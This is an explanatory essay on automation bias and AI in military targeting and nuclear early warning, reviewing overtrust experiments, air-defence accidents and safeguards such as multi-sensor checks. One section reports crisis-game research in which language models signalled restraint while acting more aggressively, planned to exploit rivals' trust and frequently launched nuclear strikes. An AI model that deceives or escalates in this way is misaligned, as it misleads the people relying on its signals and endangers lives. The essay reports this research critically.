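Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already identified some anomalies. Nobody has published how many errors they miss or how often they flag sound intelligence.

The value of the new functions depends on which data they can read. If they re-examine only the information already in Maven, they could not have found the 2019 note, which was in an unconnected system. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software should compare military records with public services such as Google Maps, which would provide evidence from outside the database. For Minab, a person could have made a similar check using the school's website. The new functions may also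 encourage the habit that Bloomberg's sources criticised, because staff who already expected Maven to catch old data now have more reason to leave the checking to it.

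## Why people trust machines that seem intelligent

The staff who expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence thought the software was checking for it when it was not. People have overestimated computers in this way since at least 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in each typed sentence, swapped the pronouns and turned part of the sentence into a question. A user who typed that she was unhappy might be asked how long she had been unhappy. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private.

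ELIZA imitated a therapist, who can ask questions for an hour without stating a fact, so the format hid how little the program could do. Language models do state facts, and their fluency can make a false claim about a ship or a missile sound informed. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA. Her request shows that people can respond socially to a program even when they know it is one, but not that she would have taken its advice.

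Johnson argues in his 2021 article that escalation depends on how each side perceives the other's motives and intentions. In a 2024 article in *Global Society*, he predicted that soldiers would tend to treat military AI as human. A soldier who thinks of a program as a colleague may assume that it understands the mission and will notice when something is odd. Johnson's argument is theoretical, but experiments have tested parts of it.

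### What counts as too much trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement.

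A simple model shows when deferring is a mistake. Suppose an officer must decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, and both are equally likely. The officer is right with probability *h*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the machine is

*m* × (1 − *h*) / (*m* × (1 − *h*) + *h* × (1 − *m*))

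When an officer and a machine disagree, the machine is more likely than not to be right exactly when its accuracy, *m*, is greater than the officer's, *h*. An officer who is right 72% of the time should defer to a machine that is right 90% of the time, because the machine will be right in 78% of their disagreements. If the machine is only guessing, that figure falls to 28% and the officer should keep their own first answer.

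Officers rarely know *m* for a given case, so they have to estimate it, and a machine that seems intelligent can raise their estimate without being more reliable. Keating calls the false report about the Chinese ship a textbook example of automation bias. The label may fit the analyst who used the chatbot, but it fits the commanders less well because they did not know that AI had helped to write the report.

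### Random advice in a simulated strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people took worthless advice from a robot. Each participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemy fighters and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot described itself as fallible in its opening speech.

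In the laboratory, 135 people got 72% of their first identifications right. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell to 54%. In an online version, 423 people reversed 67% when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Accuracy can fall below 50% because a person who starts out 65% right and reverses two-thirds of their identifications at random will end up wrong more often than right.

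When the robot agreed with them, people almost never changed their answers, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. But the robot agreed at random, so its agreement was equally likely whether they were right or wrong and gave them no reason to be more confident.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than its image on a screen. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their answers after a human-like robot disagreed, 68.9% after a talking machine with no human features did, and 65.1% when the disagreement appeared only in a text box. People rated even the text-only machine about 4 out of 5 for intelligence, and those who rated a machine as more intelligent deferred to it more.

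Online participants also rated the machine's skill at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring would have been the correct choice if these ratings had been accurate. They were not, but participants had little basis for better ones because nobody told them which answers had been correct. They may also have assumed that researchers would not supply a useless adviser. The participants were not soldiers, and the task was hard by design, so the reversal rates are probably a poor guide to how a trained crew would behave.

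The machine also led some participants away from killing. Participants changed their minds less readily after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies, which suggests that they took the stakes seriously.

### How knowledge of AI changes deference

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI defer to it less, in a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones from a few features and practised five times with feedback. They then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, an adviser gave a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described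 the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person on their knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the lowest score to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for people with the highest score. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge know when to check it.

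The evidence for this account is weaker than the curve suggests. Half the advice was correct, so switching was not always an error, and a low rate of switching could mean good judgement or stubbornness. The high end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Other results are easier to interpret. People switched more when the task was harder and less when they had done well in practice, as they should under the model of *m* and *h*.

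In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could work out the right answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
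|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the machine's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the machine was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The percentages in the second row understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimate that 8% of cadets and 18% of the public followed the advice when it was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

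Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets are as prone to it as the public. That conclusion is doubtful, because people who were right from the start, and so had no reason to switch, seem to be counted as having rejected correct advice. Participants would have received AI advice in four-ninths of the five easier rounds, or about 1,560 rounds for 702 people. The table's 1,592 is so close that it must include rounds in which the machine agreed with the person's first answer. If participants did as well in the table's rounds as in practice, about 200 of the cadets' 229 cases and 410 of the public's 718 were simple agreement. Real rejections would then make up about 6% of the cadets' rounds and 19% of the public's. These figures are rough, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

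The cadets also seem to have paid more attention to whether the adviser deserved trust. They switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while comparable members of the public switched at almost the same rate for both.

Kahn and colleagues suggest military training as a likely cause of the difference between the cadets and the public, but they did not test it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The public also scored only 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, and none had yet served as an officer.

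### Fluent answers and persuasive explanations

The aircraft test used a bare recommendation, but a language model surrounds its recommendation with prose, which can itself raise a reader's confidence. In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' answers overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

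In another 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model when it explained its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. So an explanation can help a reader who looks for flaws in it, but its presence alone is almost no evidence that the answer is right. Neither study tested military staff or put participants in an emergency.

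A precise number can have a similar effect. The Irregular Warfare Center's article describes a hypothetical official who receives an assessment that a launch is 94% probable, from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The article gives no data on how officials would respond, but the example is a good one because "94%" looks like a measurement even if it is only a classifier's score.

Familiarity may matter more than appearance. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work on simulated command tasks for three months, 41 with a robot assistant that had an animated face and 21 with a human assistant. The cadets then chose among five options in a war scenario, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Afterwards, their assistant recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths, which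 was to sacrifice the civilians. About 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their choice.

When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 cadets who had moved changed their choice again, and about half of the 30 ended up where they had started. This looks more like uncertainty than obedience to a machine. Every cadet received advice, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds if they had just been asked again. The groups were also too small to show that robots and people are equally persuasive, since chance could hide a difference of about 25 points. In their written explanations, cadets cited outcomes, duties to protect, trust in their teammate and personal values.

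Past success is a better reason to trust a machine, but it also makes users less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Users of a reliable system have little reason to keep checking it, so they are least prepared for its rare mistakes. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, a system that gives 100 correct answers in a row could still have an error rate as high as 3%, and that estimate applies only to questions like those 100.

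### When people distrust the machine

People also reject good advice from algorithms. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. However, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that most people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

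These results are compatible. People tend to defer to a machine when they doubt their own ability and have not seen it fail, as in the simulated strike. They tend to resist when they have seen it fail or feel expert themselves. A warning officer could do both with the same system. The officer regularly sees false alarms and may come to discount alarms, but never sees a missed attack, because there has not been one, and so may trust the all-clear too much.

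Surveys of military personnel also find mixed attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues report that, in work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, the Americans surveyed trusted AI in theory but held conservative views on its proper use and oversight. The West Point cadets were both more excited about AI than the comparable public and more worried about its dangers. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 7. These answers reflect officers' general views of AI and are weak evidence of how an officer will respond to a warning on a screen.

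### Three air-defence errors

In the three real air defence cases below, crews had a machine's output and little time. Nobody was deceiving them.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and its crew took the airliner for an attacking fighter. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, while members of the crew reported it descending towards the ship. Psychologists who advised the investigation suggested that the crew expected an attack and fitted what they saw to that expectation. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, but they overstate it when they write that Aegis had "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner". The recorded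 data was right, but the crew seem to have misread or missed it rather than considered and rejected it.

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 come closer to being cases of automation bias. On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet, and on 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe both contributed, and established practice favoured the automated settings. The Tornado was wrongly classified as a missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to act on that classification. British investigators reported that the crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system.

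A crew that trusts a machine because the army trained it to is following instructions. Kahn and colleagues would blame the organisation, not individual bias, if its procedures demand more trust than the machine's reliability justifies. Accounts of Israel's Lavender software differ on where the fault lies. Keating repeats *+972 Magazine*'s report that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices. Kahn and colleagues, citing the *Washington Post*, think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Teaching operators to be sceptical would help much more if they were approving the software's choices without scrutiny than if they were applying a standard set by their commanders.

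The most recent case is harder to classify. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy's finding that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing such missiles and drones at the carrier group that night.

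Much of the equipment that should have corrected the mistake was not working properly. The link that shares aircraft positions between ships had failed repeatedly, the radar aircraft overhead had problems, and the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The Identification Friend or Foe system, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, had failed intermittently during the deployment, but the people on watch did not know at the time that it was faulty.

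A fault that the crew doesn't know about can make a friendly aircraft's silence look like strong evidence of a missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system normally gets an answer from 98% of friendly aircraft and from no enemy missiles. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If a fault stops the system from receiving answers from 40% of friendly aircraft, silence is only 2.5 times as likely from a missile, but a crew unaware of the fault will still treat it as strong evidence. Nobody has said publicly that the Gettysburg's crew reasoned this way, and TWZ does not report whether a person or the system first labelled the jet as a missile.

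| Case | Did operators defer to the machine? | Did they misread it? | Did they lack time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 (accident) | No, its data contradicted them | Yes | Partly: about seven minutes from the airliner's take-off, during a gun battle |
| Patriot, 2003 (machine error that crews did not stop) | Largely | No, the machine's own classification was wrong | Yes, at least with the Tornado |
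| Gettysburg, 2024 (accident, with machine faults) | Unclear, though they did not know of the friend-or-foe fault | Unclear | Partly, but investigators thought the shot avoidable |

The investigators blamed the captain's decision, which they judged wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". They also found that he had little grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Other people had information that the captain needed, and some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. This lack of practice with the group explains the case at least as well as misplaced trust in a computer does. The Navy has since found that the friend-or-foe software problem affected other ships, and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

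### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. They played 21 crisis games against each other and against copies of themselves, for 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which the rival saw later. Sometimes the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

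The models' signals matched their actions about 70% of the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. Payne calls this deception, and some of the models' written reasoning includes plans to exploit a rival's trust. All three models treated using nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold but often crossed it. Each launched a tactical nuclear strike in 64% to 86% of its games. None chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

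In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Its rivals had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini's assessment included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real strike, but Gemini forecast only a threat, and GPT-5.2 launched a strategic strike.

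These games do not show that a model advising a commander would deceive that commander. Payne's rules required a signal and an action separately, which encouraged mismatches, and the models' targets were rivals in a game. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. No people took part, so the games provide no evidence of whether a human would have believed the models' reasoning or acted on it. The Irregular Warfare Center's article overstates the results by treating the games as proof that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo. It also claims that no model chose de-escalation under acute pressure. Payne claims only that models never conceded, though they did reduce the level of violence. In 45 of their choices, they returned to the starting position.

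The results still matter for advisers. An officer who had used GPT-5.2 in exercises without deadlines would have good reason to think it cautious, but a real crisis would probably have a deadline. Gemini's assessment shows that a model can describe a danger clearly and still make a forecast that fails to account for it, so a reader impressed by the analysis could accept a bad prediction. In one of the final turns, GPT-5.2 described several nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". A commander who adopted that description could cause what Johnson calls inadvertent escalation, in which one side crosses a threshold that it considers harmless but the other side does not.

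### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training works best when it includes the machine's failures. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw some of the aid's mistakes in training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not remove it. Warning crews already practise with simulated attacks, so they could also practise with software that is sometimes wrong. Seeing failures could, however, push some of them towards the distrust that Dietvorst's team found.

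Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An officer who must answer mainly for speed might not get this benefit.

Expressions of doubt can reduce people's trust in unreliable answers from a machine. In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, and some of them saw answers from a language model. When the model's answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Less personal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. In a warning centre, hedging would have to appear mostly on wrong answers to be useful, because officers would learn to ignore it if it appeared on every answer.

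Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing an explanation, but people liked them least. Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar measures for decisions about using force.

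The simulated strike and aircraft experiments suggest that having people answer before a machine does may not stop them from deferring to it. Every participant in the simulated strike answered before the robot did, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. The participants in the aircraft test also answered first. Committing to an answer gives people a position to defend, but someone only 50% confident in it will soon give it up. People who abandoned their answers in the simulated strike had been about 49% confident in them in the laboratory, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs.

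Asking people for a judgement before they see a machine's advice can also make them reject good advice. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's reading agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. For a warning officer, the second effect could do more harm than the first does good, because a colleague at another sensor may have the evidence that settles the question.

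No published study has tested any of these remedies on warning crews in a simulated attack. The remedies also take time. Four officers who each spent 30 seconds forming a private judgement before seeing the software's would use two of the president's ten minutes if they did so one after another, or half a minute if they did so at the same time.

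## Ways to check a warning independently

A colleague at another sensor can help an officer settle a question that further thought alone cannot, but only if the colleague's evidence has a different origin. If the same fault or forger could have produced both pieces of evidence, they count as one piece, however many screens show them.

Whether two sources can check each other independently depends on the fault. Two infrared satellites that watch a missile field from different angles are independent checks against sunlight on a cloud, which may cause a false alarm in only one of them, but not against an error in ground software that processes the data from both. In a simpler case described by Hayes, American sensors send the same warning over a fast line and over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software at the receiving end deletes the second copy. It is right to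 delete it, because the copy shows that the slow line works but adds no evidence of a missile.

### Sensors that work by different physics

Requiring both infrared and radar evidence protects the warning chain where sensor data enters it, because a forger would have to feed matching false signals into two systems. This check worked in 1983, when Soviet radars detected none of the five missiles that satellites had reported.

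The main drawback of checking a satellite warning against radar is the time it takes. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute estimate for missiles fired from Russia. A satellite detects the launch after one minute, and by the fourth minute warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America. Radars detect the missiles only between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. To detect them sooner, land-based radars have to be close to an adversary's missiles, as CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* explains. The president's briefing on his options starts at about the ninth minute, before any radar evidence arrives, and he must decide by about the seventeenth. He might therefore have only two minutes to consider the radar evidence.

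Sensor coverage is also incomplete. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed, STRATCOM rated a kind of sensor "green" if it covered at least 75% of a threat area. If infrared and radar each cover exactly 75%, they may overlap on only half of the area. A launch from the other half would appear on only one kind of sensor, so it could not meet a two-sensor rule.

Gaps in coverage also weaken the evidence from a sensor that detects nothing. In the invented crisis example, an alarm implied a 90% chance of attack. If working radars would detect 99% of real attacks and they detect nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. But if they cover only three-quarters of the places from which a few missiles might come, detecting nothing lowers the chance only to about 70%. An officer who doesn't know the coverage cannot tell which case applies.

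Some weapons are hard to detect with one kind of sensor, or with any. Richter and Tom (2026) point out in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles. Blair thinks that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably go undetected for their whole flight. Officers who required confirmation from two kinds of sensor would reject a true report of such an attack. This is a real drawback, but a smaller one for a country whose forces can retaliate after the first explosion.

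Detectors of nuclear explosions rely on different physics from both radar and infrared satellites. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* lists all three as parts of attack warning. The detectors register nothing until a weapon explodes, but then they are hard to fool or misread. They are also useful for checking a report that missiles have already landed, like the false one on the Pentagon's display in June 1980.

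Even when sensors agree perfectly, they don't show why a missile was launched. On the night of 14 March 1980, sensors correctly detected Soviet submarine missiles fired from near the Kuril Islands. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that launches from that area were not unusual, but that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. More sensors of any kind would have confirmed the missile without showing that it was part of an exercise.

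Software that fuses data from several sensors into one verdict can undo the benefit of having two kinds of sensor, because it can hide whether both support the warning. Such software may be more accurate than any single sensor, and it keeps working if one fails. But suppose it multiplies the sensors' likelihood ratios and shows the commander only the combined ratio, 10,000. That figure could come from infrared and radar ratios of 100 each, which means that both sensors support the warning. It could also come from an infrared ratio of 10,000 and a radar ratio of 1, which means that the radar contributed nothing.

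Richter and Tom think that China probably has no firm two-sensor rule, partly because its researchers favour fused verdicts and fast reaction. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main worry was missing real attacks. They admit that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence whether China has such a rule, since its warning procedures are secret and research papers are an indirect guide to them. Their remedy is to show officers a separate assessment for each type of sensor alongside the fused one, which should in principle take few resources.

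### Raw data and separate test systems

Comparing a display with the raw sensor reports takes about a minute, as the 1979 alert showed. This check exposes false data that entered between the sensors and the display, but not errors made by the sensors themselves.

In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data straight to all four main command posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which passed on its own analysis. The other posts could therefore check NORAD's analysis of a submarine attack against the sensor data, but for radar evidence of land-based missiles they had only NORAD's analysis.

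Engineers and commanders made several changes after the June alerts:

- SAC's duty officer had previously alerted bomber crews on any indication of attack. Under most conditions he now had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version before doing so.
- NORAD installed a display that showed its own staff what they were sending to everyone else, and an alarm that sounded whenever a message reported actual missiles.
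- Messages that tested the lines no longer had the format of an attack warning.
- Software followed each warning through every stage of preparation to confirm that the output matched the input. GAO adds that NORAD's commander had to release all outgoing warnings.

NORAD also added an error-checking code to its messages. The sending computer calculates a short number from the message, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If a circuit has turned a zero into a two, the results won't match. This detects accidental errors but not forgeries, because anyone who knows the public formula can calculate the right number for a false message. Detecting both requires a calculation that uses a secret key, like the codes that protect launch orders.

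In response to the November 1979 accident, officials approved the separate test system they had earlier refused NORAD. Approval took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The facility in Colorado Springs cost $16 million and began work on 29 September 1980. It had no electrical connection to the live system in Cheyenne Mountain, so a simulated attack at the test facility could not reach a real display. This protection needs no judgement from the crew and takes no time during an alert. GAO concluded that false alerts like the one in 1979 should not happen again.

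Exercises still get confused with real operations when people speak or relay messages. Under the 2011 instruction, a crew begins a practice launch report by saying "exercise" three times, which helps only if the listener hears and believes it. Blair writes that he personally knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one. He gives no date and does not say how far the order went. A separate test computer would not have prevented the mistake if the practice order travelled over the live network.

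These reforms removed some causes of false events but not all of them. GAO testimony from a few years later, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, found that NORAD had dealt with the known problems but that false events continued. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) judges that the potential for a nuclear accident is as high now as it was during the Cold War.

Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the officers who decide whether an attack is under way should not be the ones responsible for responding to it, because both jobs would have to be done at a moment of extreme pressure. Everyone they consulted agreed, though almost nobody had studied the question formally. Blair's account suggests that the two jobs have since become less separate. STRATCOM has taken a larger part in assessing attacks and notifying the president, and its commander also presents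 the options and recommends one. A misjudgement by the commander could therefore affect both the assessment and the advice.

### Asking the other government

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, letters between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments opened a direct line in August 1963. It carries text rather than speech, which gives translators time and rules out voice impersonation.

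The line has been most useful for explaining real events that the other side could already see. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow what they were doing. A 1971 agreement committed both governments to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, where either could create a risk of nuclear war. A 1976 agreement, first published by the National Security Archive, covered messages under the American code word NUCFLASH, which marks nuclear incidents that could start a war.

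A simple denial has little value as evidence. If an innocent government would deny an attack 99% of the time and an attacker would deny it 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 0.96, and a denial barely lowers the officer's estimate that an attack is under way. A message from the other government becomes useful when it includes something that sensors can check, such as the intended path of a research rocket or an order for bombers to turn back. The evidence then comes from American radar, and the message only tells the radar crew what to look for.

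Advance notice of a launch is better than an explanation during an alarm. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. A crew that expects a launch can treat the detection as routine, unless the missile departs from the declared path. But the notice has to reach the crew. In January 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile launched from a submarine, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. The radar worked and Norway intended no deception. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crew.

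Hotlines also fail when one side refuses to talk. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data. The centre, which never opened, would have let each side continuously check the other's evidence. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* that governments should give modernising crisis channels the same priority and investment as missiles and submarines.

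### Checking pictures and recordings

Under Content Credentials, the main industry standard for provenance records, the camera calculates a short number from the image. Altering even one pixel would change that number. The camera then uses a secret key to sign the number along with details such as the time and the device. Editing software can add its own signed entries. Anyone can check the signatures in seconds, and the result is a valid record, a broken record or no record.

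Most files have no provenance record, partly because many websites remove such records from uploaded pictures. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of forgery. A valid record shows that a particular device recorded the file, but not that the scene was genuine. The keys and cameras can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for its new signing service after a photographer found that one of its cameras would sign an image it had not properly captured. The security agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada recommended Content Credentials in January 2025, but warned that the technology would not solve the problem alone.

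For a warning centre, the most practical use of signatures is checking satellite images that circulate online. Commercial satellite companies could sign images when they first process them, so an analyst could confirm that a picture is the one the company took. Without signatures, the analyst can fetch the original from the company's archive and compare the two. Both methods detect changes made after the company released the picture, but not forgery by someone inside the company.

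Detection software examines the file for traces of synthesis and returns a score, usually within seconds or minutes. The score establishes less than provenance does, and detectors are much less accurate outside the laboratory. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on fakes and genuine items that people had shared or reported in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates the two, published detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier test collections. Commercial products did better, and the best classified about 78% of the videos correctly, compared with an estimated 90% for trained forensic analysts.

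If a detector is wrong 22% of the time on both genuine and fake items, a "fake" result has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, close to the figure for trained intelligence analysts. In the earlier example of a watch centre with 20 fakes among 1,000 images, the detector would catch about 16 and wrongly flag about 216 genuine ones. The centre can use software like this to choose which items a person examines first, but it is not accurate enough to determine which items to discard.

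These results concern fakes from 2024, and both fakes and detectors have improved since. In 2026, Gazis and colleagues still described performance on unfamiliar generators as the field's central open challenge, and they note that the compression websites apply can change the traces detectors look for. A forger can also test a fake on a commercial detector before releasing it. Even a perfect detector could not settle whether a warning is true, because missiles could be in the air even if one video is fake.

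### Checking a report that software helped to write

Labelling machine-produced analysis is a safeguard at the point where software enters the chain. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps for the American government, said that the agency had begun to issue some reports produced entirely by machine. These carried a label stating that "no human hands" had taken part. The report on the Chinese ship had no such label.

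A label on a report adds no evidence about the cargo, but it can correct a mistaken belief about how much checking has already happened. Shaw and colleagues report an expert's concern that polished briefings from a language model could lead a president to assume that his subordinates had exercised judgement on every point. If every report carries a label, however, readers may ignore the labels as easily as they ignore hedges on every answer.

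A source list is more useful because it lets somebody repeat the work. American intelligence rules require finished analysis to cite its sources, but a citation helps only if the reader can open the original. Software can invent a citation or cite a real document for a claim it does not support, so someone has to read the cited passage. That takes minutes if the document is on the same network and hours if another agency holds it. For the Chinese ship, the essential step was to compare the claim about nuclear components with the manifest.

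A second analyst should check the warning without seeing the machine's answer or the first analyst's. The best evidence for this comes from fingerprint work. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experts a pair of prints that the expert had matched years earlier, and said the pair came from a well-known mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called the prints a match. In that 2004 case, FBI examiners had wrongly matched an Oregon lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to a print from the Madrid train bombings, and colleagues who knew the first examiner's conclusion had confirmed it.

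Working blind protects against a hallucination or a misreading, but not against a forged manifest, because both analysts would read the same forgery. To detect a forgery, commanders need evidence from outside the document, such as port records or an inspection. After writing down a judgement, the reviewer should still consult colleagues, which the radiologists became less likely to do.

### When two AI tools agree

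Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule" for early warning, under which several distinct AI models would vote. The idea came from interviews with 32 experts, not from an experiment. If three models are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in only about 0.03% of cases. But if a fifth of each model's errors come from a weakness that all three share, the majority will be wrong in about 0.22% of cases, roughly seven times as often.

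Programs often share weaknesses even when separate teams write them. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students independently produced 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people find the same parts of a problem difficult.

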